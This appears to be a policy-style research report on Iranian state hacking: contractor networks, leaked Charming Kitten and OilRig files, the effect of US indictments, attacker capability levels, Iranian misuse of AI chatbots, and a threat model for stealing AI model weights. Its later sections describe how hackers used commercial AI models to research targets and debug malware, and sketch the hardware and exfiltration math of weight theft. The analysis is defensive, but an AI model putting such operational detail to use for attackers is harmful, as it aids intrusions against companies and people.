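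## Contractors, leaked files and the effect of indictments

Many people who hack for Iran work, at least on paper, for private companies. The Revolutionary Guards' Shahid Shoostari unit is apparently the same operation as the contractor Emennet Pasargad. France blames the unit for the 2023 hack of Charlie Hebdo, and the contractor's employees allegedly sent threatening emails to American voters in 2020. Recorded Future's *Leaks and Revelations* (2024) cites Lab Dookhtegan, an anonymous Iranian anti-government group, for the link between the two.

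A company that works for an intelligence agency gives it skilled staff and some deniability. But the company also has directors, invoices and a payroll, so leakers can steal its records and American prosecutors can identify people to charge.

### Tasking, pay and competition

Some companies seem to get their orders through "cyber centres" attached to the agencies. Lab Dookhtegan claims, for example, that Afkar System supplied services to Center 2060, a hacking centre under the IRGC's Intelligence Organization. Recorded Future thinks such centres shield the agency behind the work. Its researchers told Dark Reading that some centres also give other groups access to hacked networks.

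Levi Gundert of Recorded Future told The Cipher Brief that the Iranian government divides its projects among contractors. His company's 2018 study *Iran's Hacker Hierarchy Exposed* estimated that more than 50 contractors were competing for this work and said that only those who delivered results got paid. Competition lets an agency drop a weak team. But the study warned that if Tehran wanted a destructive attack quickly, it might hire less loyal people who would be "more difficult to control" (quoted by OODA Loop).

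The competing companies may be less separate than they appear. Recorded Future found the same people listed on several boards in Iranian company records. One man was listed as a director of both Eleyanet Gostar (another name for Emennet Pasargad) and Mahak Rayan Afraz, a company linked to the group behind the Marcella Flores persona. However, many directors probably use false names, and some of the records are unverified.

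Contractors can also work for both rival agencies. American prosecutors say the Mabna Institute hacked universities for the Guards. But the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, an August 2026 announcement, describes several of the Mabna defendants as members of a group that has often hacked for the intelligence ministry (MOIS) since at least 2023. The Treasury says they have stolen data from American energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals, technology firms and banks.

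The ministry does not fully control these hackers. The Treasury says some of them put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations, and that in spring 2025 two of them stole data from an Iranian telecoms company. Lab Dookhtegan makes a similar but unconfirmed claim that the head of Afkar System hacked Iran's register of mining rights and used the information to trade in mines.

### What five companies did

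ITSecTeam and Mersad carried out the attacks on American bank websites that began in late 2011. The US Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* (2016) alleges that each company built its own network of hijacked computers and ran its own part of the campaign. The attacks hit 46 companies, mostly in finance, on more than 176 days. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with them. Anderson and Sadjadpour put the damage much higher, at hundreds of millions.

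At ITSecTeam, one man supervised the project, another rented servers and a third wrote malware. The malware writer received credit towards his compulsory military service, a reward that cost the government almost nothing. Mersad's founders came from hacker groups and had boasted of breaking into NASA's servers. One of them also trained Iranian intelligence staff.

In 2013 the man who rented servers for ITSecTeam repeatedly entered the control system of the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York. He could read the water level and would normally have been able to move the sluice gate, but workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance. In its announcement, the Justice Department did not identify anyone who told him to do this.

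Rana Intelligence Computing worked for MOIS. The United States sanctioned it and 45 people associated with it in September 2020, accusing them of spying on Iranian dissidents and journalists and on foreign travel companies. Recorded Future cites Kaspersky's finding that the hackers behind Rana had also targeted foreign diplomatic missions inside Iran.

Emennet Pasargad has changed its name repeatedly. The United States sanctioned it as Net Peygard Samavat in February 2019 and as Emennet Pasargad in November 2021, after the voter emails. Company records show that it went into liquidation on 10 August 2023, with a sanctioned board member in charge. American officials confirmed the first change of name, but the claim about the latest successor comes from Lab Dookhtegan, which says a company called Ayandeh Sazan Sepehr Aria has taken over the work under the same supervisor.

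The United States sanctioned Ravin Academy in October 2022 for teaching hacking and recruiting students for MOIS. Three years later the researcher Nariman Gharib published a database of 1,051 people who had enrolled in its courses, according to The Hacker News (2026). The list shows who might have been available to recruiters, but many of the students may only have wanted a qualification in computer security.

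### OilRig's tools on Telegram

In March 2019 Lab Dookhtegan began publishing OilRig's hacking tools on Telegram. The tools included web shells and a backdoor that hid its messages in the lookups computers make to find websites. The leakers also posted stolen passwords, lists of hacked organisations, and names and photographs of people they accused of working for MOIS.

After the leak, security companies could search customers' networks for OilRig's exact tools, and organisations on the leaked lists could learn that the group had broken into them. But other hackers could also copy the tools. OilRig broke into more networks in 2023 and 2024, so it was able to replace the methods that the leak exposed.

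Nobody has publicly identified the leakers. They present themselves as dissidents and may be, but a foreign intelligence service or a rival Iranian agency would also have had a motive. In 2020 Recorded Future reported allegations that Iran's agencies had sabotaged one another, which makes a rival agency's involvement conceivable but is not evidence of it.

Each of Lab Dookhtegan's later claims should be checked separately. Recorded Future found that anti-government sources often contradict one another about names and ranks, and that Iranian agents could feed these sources false information.

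### Charming Kitten's paperwork

Gatewatcher's *Data breach* reports that the first internal files from Charming Kitten, whose activity overlaps with APT42's, appeared online on 30 September 2025. An anonymous group calling itself KittenBusters published more in instalments it called episodes.

DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes leaked monthly reports in which operators recorded their hours, the tasks they had finished and the success rate of their phishing. Supervisors set quotas, combined the results and added remarks such as "approved" or "retrain on template variance". Separate teams handled software flaws, stolen passwords, phishing and the reading of victims' mail.

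The teams depended on each other's results. In a campaign that began in May 2022, one team broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws that Microsoft had already patched. The hackers copied each organisation's address book, which gave the phishing team new people to write to. Phished passwords gave the hackers access to more mailboxes, so the campaign could continue even if a victim patched its server.

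DomainTools interprets these records as those of a state bureaucracy rather than a contractor, but it also reports that the operators were paid through front companies controlled by a Guards official. Such companies mainly hide government employees, whereas Mabna had its own customers and sold stolen articles to the public. In Iran's company register, both the front companies and Mabna would look like private businesses.

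Timesheets described by CloudSEK, an Indian security company, show monthly totals of more than 202 hours for one operator and about 165 for two others. Two men who attacked Israeli websites recorded only 44 and 55 hours. They may have worked part-time, or logged only the hours they spent on one project.

The fourth instalment contained the group's purchasing records. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) describes a ledger of 55 bitcoin payments for servers and web domains between October 2023 and December 2024. The report gives an average payment of about $56 in one place and a typical range of 12 to 18 euros in another. Even at the higher figure, the payments total about $3,100 over 14 months. The ledger leaves out salaries, but it shows how little the group needed to spend abroad.

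The same records listed a web domain of Moses Staff, the supposed activist group that encrypted Israeli companies' disks. This strengthens the case that Moses Staff works for Iran, but it doesn't prove that the same hackers did both the phishing and the encryption, because two teams could share a purchasing office.

### Are the files genuine?

To show that the leak was authentic, CloudSEK first pointed to its Persian text, Iranian calendar dates and working hours that matched Tehran's, all of which a competent forger could imitate. Its later report, *Kitten Had the Map all Along* (2026), relies on evidence that is much harder to fake. Bitcoin payments in the files matched transactions on the public blockchain, and passwords in the files worked on servers that were still running. The leaked source code for the BellaCiao malware also matched a 2023 analysis by the security company Bitdefender.

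These checks make it very likely that the leakers had real access to the group's systems. Someone could still have added a few false documents to the thousands of real ones, and CloudSEK says parts of the collection remain unverified. Analysts disagree about which unit the files describe. DomainTools places the hackers under Unit 50 of the IRGC's Intelligence Organization, while CloudSEK places them in Department 40 of that organization's Unit 1500.

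As with the 2019 leak, nobody has established who leaked these files. An employee, a dissident with stolen passwords or an enemy intelligence service could have obtained them. The leakers wanted to expose the hackers, so they had no reason to publish anything that made the hackers look harmless.

### Skill and routine in the leaked files

CloudSEK found that the hackers had exploited a flaw in ScreenConnect, a program for controlling computers remotely, within 24 hours of the flaw being published. Yet they broke into a Jordanian university through a flaw published in 2012. This suggests that the organisation quickly adopts flaws found by others and keeps using old ones for as long as they work. The hackers also took more than 74 gigabytes of data from Qistas, a legal services company.

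The group was careless about its own security. Its purchasing records held more than 80 email addresses with their passwords in plain text. DomainTools found that some servers and passwords still worked weeks after the leak. Once leaked, the paperwork that let supervisors monitor staff also showed outsiders what equipment the group used.

Routine also makes Charming Kitten resilient. An organisation with written instructions can train a replacement when someone leaves, and a new server costs only a few dollars to rent. The group was still phishing in March 2026, five months after the leak.

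### Ten years of charges, sanctions and rewards

When prosecutors announced charges in 2016 over the bank attacks, James Comey, then director of the FBI, promised that naming the hackers would "change behavior". The table lists the main American actions since then. The last column lists later events, which the action may not have caused.

| Date | American action | Known arrests | What followed |
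|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Charges against seven men at ITSecTeam and Mersad | None | The bank attacks had already stopped in 2013 |
| March 2018 | Charges and sanctions against nine Mabna defendants | None of the nine | New phishing sites within three weeks |
| February 2019 | Charges against Monica Witt and four hackers; sanctions on Net Peygard Samavat | None | The company changed its name; voter emails in October 2020 |
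| September 2020 | Sanctions on Rana; charges against three men over thefts from satellite companies | None | No clear public evidence of the effect |
| November 2021 | Charges against two Emennet Pasargad contractors; sanctions on the company | None | Liquidation in 2023 and a reported successor |
| September–October 2022 | Sanctions on MOIS and Ravin Academy | Not applicable | Hacking by MOIS groups continued |
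| February 2024 | Sanctions on six officials of the IRGC-CEC | Not applicable | More attacks on industrial equipment, some blamed on a group under this command |
| April 2024 | Charges, sanctions and a reward over hacking of US government departments and companies | None when announced | No clear public evidence of the effect |
| September 2024 | Charges against three Guards hackers over the Trump campaign files | None | In 2025 "Robert" still threatened to sell emails |
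| August 2026 | Charges against 17 Mabna defendants; sanctions on five hackers; rewards | One, Amir Barati | Too recent to judge |

An indictment allows police in a cooperative country to arrest the defendant, while sanctions freeze any property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with the person. Sanctions can come long after charges. IBTimes UK's *US sanctions 7 Iranians and a security firm for role in cyberattacks* dates the sanctions on ITSecTeam and the seven men to September 2017, 18 months after the charges. In April 2024, by contrast, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against four men on the same day that the Treasury sanctioned them and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information.

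In August 2026 the State Department offered the same sum for information leading to the location of five Mabna defendants, including Behzad Mesri, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The money might tempt a colleague to talk, and hackers who fear that may trust each other less. No public evidence yet shows that anyone has come forward.

### The case that the measures work

Barati's extradition from Montenegro is the clearest success. Police arrested him two months before prosecutors made the charges against him public. The secrecy probably helped, because he might not have gone on holiday in Montenegro if he had known that the United States wanted him. Publishing an indictment removes the chance of surprise but restricts the defendant's travel for years. Four of the seven men charged in 2016 were 25 or younger, so they may have to avoid much of the world for most of their working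 lives.

Charges may also make hiring harder. Recorded Future thinks they probably discourage skilled people from joining contractors openly, and that bad publicity helps explain why companies such as Emennet Pasargad close and reopen under other names. It gives no hiring figures. A new name might also solve the recruitment problem fairly easily. The damage could be greater for contractors that want foreign customers. Leaked documents, which Recorded Future could not verify, suggest that another Guards-linked company, Sabrin Kish, signed an agreement with the Iraqi government.

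The 2025 leak offers more direct evidence that restrictions slowed the hackers. According to CloudSEK, Facebook restricted an operator's account after detecting a card under sanctions, and Microsoft suspended other accounts because of problems with phone verification. The operators bought four to six SIM cards for each platform. But these obstacles came from broad sanctions and the platforms' own rules, so they are weak evidence of the effect of indicting a particular hacker.

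Public charges can help victims even if they do not deter the attackers. In 2024 the FBI described Pioneer Kitten's methods and listed its bitcoin addresses, so companies could search their systems for the same traces and exchanges could block payments. Announcements can also involve other governments. Montenegro had to cooperate before an American court could try Barati, and in August 2026 the Treasury said it would give every country a deadline to shut down Iran-linked financial activity. The Treasury's demand carried a threat of sanctions, so countries might comply without sharing the American view.

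### The case that they fail

Mesri already faced charges over the hack of HBO when the Treasury sanctioned him in March 2018. In February 2019 it sanctioned him again, for his work with Net Peygard Samavat, and prosecutors charged him in the Witt case. The Treasury now says that he has helped to lead a hacking group since at least 2023. If that is true, being publicly named in two sets of charges and two rounds of sanctions did not stop him from hacking.

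Hackers who stay in Iran have little to fear from an American court, and the state can reward them with money or relief from military service. Charges may tie them more closely to the state, because they have fewer other employers if they cannot safely work abroad. No public study has measured this effect.

Hacking groups can also recover quickly from exposure. Handala had a new website a day after the American government seized its domains. By June, Recorded Future (2026) was reporting that other personas under the same brand had tried to recruit people for sabotage and assassinations, and that their reach had grown during the war.

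Recorded Future's researchers think indictments and sanctions make business harder for contractors, but told Dark Reading that the measures were unlikely to deter Iran from hacking. The evidence fits that view. The measures have brought one man before an American court and caused some difficulty for others, but there is no good evidence that they have changed behaviour as Comey promised.

### Why counting attacks cannot settle it

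The bank attacks had ended almost three years before prosecutors announced charges in 2016, so the long quiet period after the charges is not evidence that they stopped the attacks. The lull that followed the 2015 nuclear deal also contributed to that quiet.

A rise in attacks is equally ambiguous. If sanctions drove away a quarter of a contractor's applicants while a war led the ministry to double its hacking budget, attacks might increase even though the sanctions had worked, because the increase would have been larger without them. The 2026 war makes this problem especially severe, since it gave every Iranian agency a reason to attack at the same time.

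The number of known attacks also depends on who is looking for them. An indictment that describes a group's methods helps security companies find more of its past work, so this number can rise even as actual attacks fall. A group that changes its tools to avoid recognition may seem to disappear. Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (August 2026) reported that cyberattacks had affected water utilities in at least 12 American states. Some officials suspected Iran, but CISA had not publicly blamed anyone. Including those cases in the Iranian total could change the trend for the whole year.

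Records from inside the contractors would be more useful. They would support the claim that indictments and sanctions hurt a company if they showed that, after it was sanctioned, fewer people applied, pay rose for the same work, or employees resigned because they were afraid to travel. Researchers could then compare that company with similar ones that the United States had not yet named. CloudSEK's summary of the 2025 files mentions blocked accounts and a rejected card, but no hacker who refused work for fear of prosecution.

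## Technical skill against well-defended targets

Charming Kitten was quick to exploit new software flaws but careless with its own passwords. Iranian hackers in general are so uneven in ability that a single grade would mislead, and it is more useful to judge each skill separately.

### The strongest and weakest examples

| Skill | Strongest documented example | Weakest documented example |
|---|---|---|
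| Finding new flaws | No confirmed case | OilRig reused someone else's published code to attack Windows in 2024 |
| Using published flaws quickly | Charming Kitten exploited a ScreenConnect flaw within 24 hours | The same group used a flaw from 2012 against a Jordanian university |
| Writing malware | UNC1860's modified Windows driver | Agrius's first version of Apostle, which could not find any files to wipe |
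| Attacking cloud accounts | Storm-1084's use of an account-synchronising login to delete cloud servers | Password spraying |
| Staying hidden | UNC1860's implants, which wait for a signal | A joint MuddyWater and Lyceum operation that ESET judged noisy |
| Patience | About 14 months inside the Albanian government's network before destroying data | CyberAv3ngers' attacks on any Unitronics device with a weak password |
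| Keeping their own secrets | Pioneer Kitten hid its nationality from its criminal partners | MuddyWater gave Google's chatbot the address and encryption key of its own server |

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. None of the main Iranian cases, from Shamoon to the French refrigerators, includes a confirmed one. Iran may still have some, since nobody has published how the hackers got into Stryker or the South Korean electronics manufacturer. But Iranian hackers have often broken in without exploiting any software flaw. In the 2026 attacks on American industrial controllers, the exposed machines accepted connections from the manufacturers' own software, as Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains.

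UNC1860, a group with apparent ties to the intelligence ministry (MOIS), is the best evidence that some Iranian hackers are highly skilled. Most backdoors regularly contact the hackers' server, and defenders can notice the outgoing connections. Mandiant reported in 2024 that UNC1860's backdoors instead waited for an incoming message, which on a public web server can look like an ordinary visit. The group had also modified a driver from an Iranian antivirus product to protect its own files from changes. Such drivers run in the core of Windows, where a programming mistake can crash the whole computer.

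The malware that Cavern Manticore used in Israel in 2026 also shows careful work. Its developers compiled different parts in three formats, which made the code harder to analyse, according to SC Media's *Iranian hackers use new modular C2 framework against Israeli organizations* (2026).

Password spraying requires much less skill. In October 2021 Microsoft described a group, probably working for Iran, that had tried common passwords on the Office 365 accounts of more than 250 organisations, many of them American or Israeli defence technology companies. The hackers got into fewer than 20, but even a low success rate can give them access to a defence company's email. Requiring a second login factor would normally have stopped them.

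Most of the victims had left known flaws unpatched, kept factory passwords or otherwise made the hackers' work easier. Iranian hackers have sometimes failed against stronger defences, as Agrius apparently did with its new wipers in 2023.

There is little public evidence that Iranian hackers can break directly into a well-run network. They could more plausibly get in through an IT supplier or an employee who gives them a working login, and good patching does not protect against either route.

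### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, proposed a scale for comparing attackers. Its subject was the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but the scale applies to other targets too. RAND developed it with the help of experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same five levels of "operational capacity" (OC):

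| Level | People and time | Budget | Existing resources | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
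| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top-priority operations |

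The steps between levels are large. Ten people working for six months put in five person-years of labour, and 100 people working for a year put in 20 times as much. The scale applies to individual operations rather than countries, so one agency can run a cheap OC2 attack and an OC4 attack in the same week.

The definitions do not name any country, so placing Iran on the scale requires judgement. The public evidence best supports a range from OC2 to the lower part of OC4, with most of the serious operations at OC3.

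The Unitronics attacks are at the bottom of this range or below it, since one capable person could have found the devices and entered the default password. APT42's live phishing, Cavern Manticore's intrusions through IT suppliers and MuddyWater's week-long intrusion into the Korean company fit OC3 better. They required experienced people, as well as servers and tools prepared in advance, but no published evidence suggests that 100 specialists worked on one victim.

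The argument for OC4 rests more on Iran's resources than on any single attack. Its agencies can protect hackers from arrest, recruit agents abroad and threaten a target's relatives, which an equally skilled criminal gang usually cannot do. CyberAv3ngers' long preparation for the 2026 attacks also suggests a lasting commitment. The main argument against OC4 is that no public case clearly shows Iran combining these resources in one large operation against a well-defended company.

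Charming Kitten's low spending on servers and web domains is weaker evidence against an OC4 rating than it seems. RAND points out that a state can reuse its existing tools and infrastructure, so an additional operation costs it much less than the same operation would cost a newcomer.

Nothing in the public record puts Iran at OC5, and no known Iranian operation is comparable to Stuxnet.

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds model weights, and its experts judged eight of them probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that assumes Iran can reach only OC3 may decide not to defend against those eight.

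### The attacks that nobody has found

Public cases are a biased sample of Iran's operations, because wiped networks and published stolen files are easier to notice than quiet email spying, which may never be discovered. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. They were talking about states in general, not Iran, but the same bias would make Iran's best hackers look less skilled than they are.

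Discovery can also take years. Flame, for example, went unnoticed for four or five. If Iran placed an equally well-hidden implant in 2023, defenders might not find it until 2027 or 2028.

Outsiders may also make the opposite error and overestimate how often Iranian hackers succeed, because companies rarely publicise a failed phishing email or a blocked login.

The leaked Charming Kitten files record the group's daily work whether or not a victim noticed it, so they provide a partial check on outside investigators' accounts. They show phishing, the use of published flaws and routine paperwork, much as those investigators had described. This makes it less likely that the group had a secret store of much better methods. The files provide little evidence about UNC1860 or other groups, whose own files have not leaked.

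The hidden cases are a good reason to include OC4 in the range, but they are not evidence for OC5. There would be no known attacks at that level whether Iran was hiding them or could not carry them out.

### Second tier, or third?

In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, sorted 15 countries into three tiers of cyber power and put Iran in the lowest. The United States was alone at the top, and China and Russia were in the second tier. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, and it covered more than hacking skill, including each country's digital economy, defences and influence on international rules. Japan and North Korea were also in Iran's tier, though North Korea's hackers were far more active than Japan's.

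Experts were warning in November 2026 that Iran had become a more dangerous cyber threat, according to Wall Street Journal passages quoted in Political Wire's *Iran’s New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026). The newspaper attributed the change to Iran's better grasp of tools such as AI and its greater willingness to use them against more kinds of target. It wrote that observers had long seen Iran as a "second-tier cyber threat", less sophisticated than China, Russia and North Korea.

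The evidence for greater willingness is stronger than the evidence for greater skill. Sean Tufts of Claroty said Iran had "taken the gloves off" and that politics had increased industrial hacking more than AI had (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). The refrigeration equipment in French supermarkets was so poorly protected that a hacker with the same skill could have done similar damage years earlier.

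However, some groups seem to have become more skilled. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that CyberAv3ngers moved from defacing screens to sabotaging computers used for safety. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Sabin that Iranian hackers' abilities and their readiness to use them had changed. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, said that Iranian-aligned groups had become less vocal about their operations. If so, outsiders may hear about fewer of the attacks.

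### What Iranian hackers ask AI to do

In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers. The hackers had used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers and develop scripts. An engineer might ask many of the same questions, so such misuse is hard to recognise from a single request.

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February by Google Threat Intelligence Group, gives more detail about how APT42 used Google's chatbot, Gemini. APT42 used it to search for official email addresses and to research a target's possible business partners for a believable reason to make contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a reply. Other uses included translating and explaining foreign phrases, debugging code and researching ways to exploit flaws. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

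Hackers who use a company's chatbot reveal part of their work to that company, as MuddyWater did with Google's Gemini. In November 2025 Google reported that MuddyWater had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and the encryption key. Google used the information to disrupt the group's work.

Other evidence comes from the malware itself. Recorded Future cites several examples from 2026:

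- The security company Group-IB found emojis in four places in CHAR, a MuddyWater backdoor. Human programmers rarely put emojis in the messages that help them find errors.
- HarfangLab, a French security company, found traces of AI in malware that a group it calls RedKitten sent to activists during the January protests. It concluded that AI had sped up the work but could not make up for the hackers' "lack of deep technical understanding".
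- Ababil of Minab, a persona probably tied to MOIS, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script that deleted databases at Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service, in April.

Traces of AI use in code are weaker evidence than a chatbot company's records, because a human can type an emoji or copy code that someone else generated. The same limitation applies to Check Point Research's similar finding about Nimbus Manticore (Screening Serpens). Google can see what the hackers asked Gemini, but not what they asked other companies' models or one running on their own computers.

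In July 2026 Recorded Future judged that AI had very likely sped up Iran's existing methods without creating new ones. The campaign still consisted of phishing, stolen passwords, wipers, leaks and the misuse of legitimate software. In February Google had similarly reported no "breakthrough capabilities" among state hackers in general.

### Does AI still only speed up old methods?

Later evidence partly supports the July judgement but makes it less reassuring. In September, the Hebrew-language *Google: Iran Has Moved to Using AI in Its Cyber Operations* (Kahan, 2026) reported Google's finding that Iranian and Chinese hackers were using language models for the familiar tasks of developing attack infrastructure, creating false personas and getting around organisations' security.

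Recorded Future later found signs that CyberAv3ngers was using AI in its operations. The group appears to have set up LiteLLM, a free tool that lets a program use many AI models through one connection. Servers that probably belonged to the group had also communicated with servers hosting Anthropic's Claude. According to Sabin, Recorded Future had not established whether AI played any part in the European refrigeration attacks or whether the group was preparing another attack. The server traffic also does not show what the hackers asked for or whether Claude helped them.

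Claroty spent six months studying Danfoss refrigeration equipment by hand. With AI, it later recreated the research in 28 minutes for about $6, Tufts told Sabin. Claroty sells protection for such equipment and already knew what there was to find, so a newcomer might need longer. Even if the work took a newcomer several days, a small team could study dozens of types of controller in the time it once needed for one, which would let it attack equipment it previously had no time to understand.

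In August the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and Environmental Protection Agency warned that hackers were preparing to attack Siemens controllers in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The advisory's opening calls them only "threat actors", so it is evidence of how attackers are using AI but not of Iranian involvement.

AI could help Iran most with its weakest skill, finding new flaws. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed hackers had developed with AI. The hackers were criminals, and Google singled out Chinese and North Korean groups, not Iranian ones, for their interest in finding flaws this way. By November, Google was reporting that an AI framework had autonomously turned flaws into working attacks against real victims, according to Arghire's *AI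 Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026).

Finding a flaw also takes less skill than it used to. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for the website software WordPress, used by more than 40,000 sites. Iranian hackers have far more experience than the reporter, so the lack of a confirmed Iranian zero-day is now a poor guide to what they could find next year, at least in ordinary web software.

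Well-defended software is harder to attack, but AI has reduced that work too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (October 2026) reported that the security company XBOW had used a publicly available OpenAI model to combine three flaws in Google's Chrome browser into an attack that could run code on a Windows computer. The work took six days. XBOW's staff are specialists, and Google has fixed the flaws. An Iranian team would also need to get similar help from the model without OpenAI blocking it.

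Downloadable models remove that last obstacle, because no company can watch the hackers' requests or close their accounts. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI is supercharging Iran’s cyber threat, Dream CEO Shalev Hulio warns*, Hulio, who runs the security company Dream, argues that cheap Chinese AI is already making Iranian attacks more sophisticated. He benefits from the warning because he sells cyber defences, but tests show that downloadable models are improving.

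In July the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, on building working attacks against 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier downloadable model, but remained well behind the leading closed models. The best downloadable models are probably better by now.

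The test used flaws that were already public, so it is better evidence of how quickly hackers could exploit a published flaw than of whether they could discover a new one. Such a model might let less skilled Iranian teams match Charming Kitten's speed, which would leave companies less time to install each patch.

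## Why and how Iran might target AI companies

Iran can download AI models that are only months behind the best ones, so it has less reason to steal one than AI companies might fear. It has stronger reasons to attack those companies in wartime, and to spy on or frighten the people who work for them or advise governments on AI.

### Iran's own AI programme

In November 2021 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged Iran to become one of the top ten countries in AI. Officials then wrote a roadmap for reaching that goal by 2032. It called for $8 billion of investment and 600,000 newly trained experts, according to Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025).

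The actual budgets were much smaller. Reported early funding ranges from $50 million to about $100 million. In January 2025 Iran's National Development Fund agreed to give $15.6 million to AI projects in universities and private research centres and to lend another $100 million. Recorded Future puts the United Arab Emirates' AI budget at about $1.2 billion and Saudi Arabia's at about $2 billion.

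The programme also lacked stable management and staff. The government opened a National AI Organization in July 2024, after a council that answers only to the Supreme Leader had reviewed 18,000 documents for signs of Western influence. Eight months later the news agency Tasnim suggested that the organisation might close. The Iran Migration Observatory reported in 2021 that 44 per cent of graduates were planning to emigrate.

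The shortage of chips is harder to fix. Large AI models run on specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and American export rules bar their sale to Iran. Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told The National (2025) that Iranian developers rely on "smuggled chips and second-tier solutions". In December 2024 the government announced a project to make very pure silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers build chips. But wafers are only the raw material, and Iran cannot buy from the few foreign companies that make the machines for turning them into advanced AI chips.

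Iranian developers have built on models that foreign companies publish for anyone to download. Part AI, an Iranian company, released Persian versions of models from Meta and Google. The government unveiled the national AI platform in March 2025. Its developers used an open-source framework so that the platform would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection.

The war has probably set the programme back further. By November 2026 Iran faced an American naval blockade, soaring inflation and a currency crisis, as Stephen N R describes in the Gulf News analysis *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (2026). In July Recorded Future judged that Iran's recent advances in AI appeared to depend on Russian and Chinese technology.

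### What a stolen model would need

Iran's lack of chips might seem to make a stolen model useless, but running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. For a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, the sum is simple:

- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes
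- 8 chips × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes

One server with eight chips of that size, such as Nvidia's H200, can therefore hold the whole model, leaving 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need two such servers. At half a byte, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, it would fit on four chips. One server could support a hacking team or a research institute, but not a nationwide service.

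Training the same model takes much more computation. A common rule of thumb is that each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text requires six arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. If the model uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time and learns from 15 trillion tokens, training takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second, the eight-chip server would need about 29 years.

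Smuggling eight chips is much more realistic for Iran than smuggling 8,000. A cluster of 8,000 could in theory do the work in less than two weeks, but Iran would have to smuggle in all of those chips, connect them and power them, and its engineers would probably need several attempts.

### Why downloading is usually the better choice

The same calculation applies to a model that Iran downloads legally or through an intermediary, because stolen and published weights run the same way on a server. A thief therefore gains only the stolen model's lead over the best published one. That lead is usually a matter of months, and other developers may close it while the hackers are still preparing the theft.

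Stealing the weights would be difficult. The hackers would first need an account that can read them, and AI companies have good reason to limit the number of such accounts. They would then have to copy 1,000 gigabytes without anyone noticing, which is more than 13 times as much data as Charming Kitten took from the legal services company Qistas. The copy would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months if the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to one megabit per second.

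Most of Iran's serious operations fall at the third of RAND's five levels of attacker, and stealing model weights from a well-defended company would probably take a more capable attacker. Iranian hackers can use a closed model without stealing it by opening an account under a false name. APT42 did this with Google's Gemini until Google disabled the accounts.

Iran might still try to steal model weights because a company may have an unreleased model well ahead of anything available for download, perhaps one unusually good at finding software flaws. The hackers could also benefit without running the model, by demanding a ransom for the weights, as Pay2Key did with other stolen data, or by publishing them to hurt the company. Revenge could be a motive even if the model had no technical value to Iran.

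Smaller thefts are more likely, and the Pay2Key hackers have already stolen source code from the AI chipmaker Habana Labs. Stolen code could help Iranian developers use their few chips more efficiently. Chip designs would help them less, because Iran has no factory that can make advanced chips. Prosecutors in the Google trade-secrets case do not allege that the Iranian state was involved, so the case is not evidence that the state wants such designs.

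Iran will almost certainly continue to use downloaded models and false accounts. It will probably also try to steal research and code from universities, start-ups and suppliers. It is unlikely to steal a leading model's weights from a well-defended company in the next year or two, mainly because it would gain little from such a difficult operation.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran has done its worst known damage to the cloud computing industry with drones. In early March 2026, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage.

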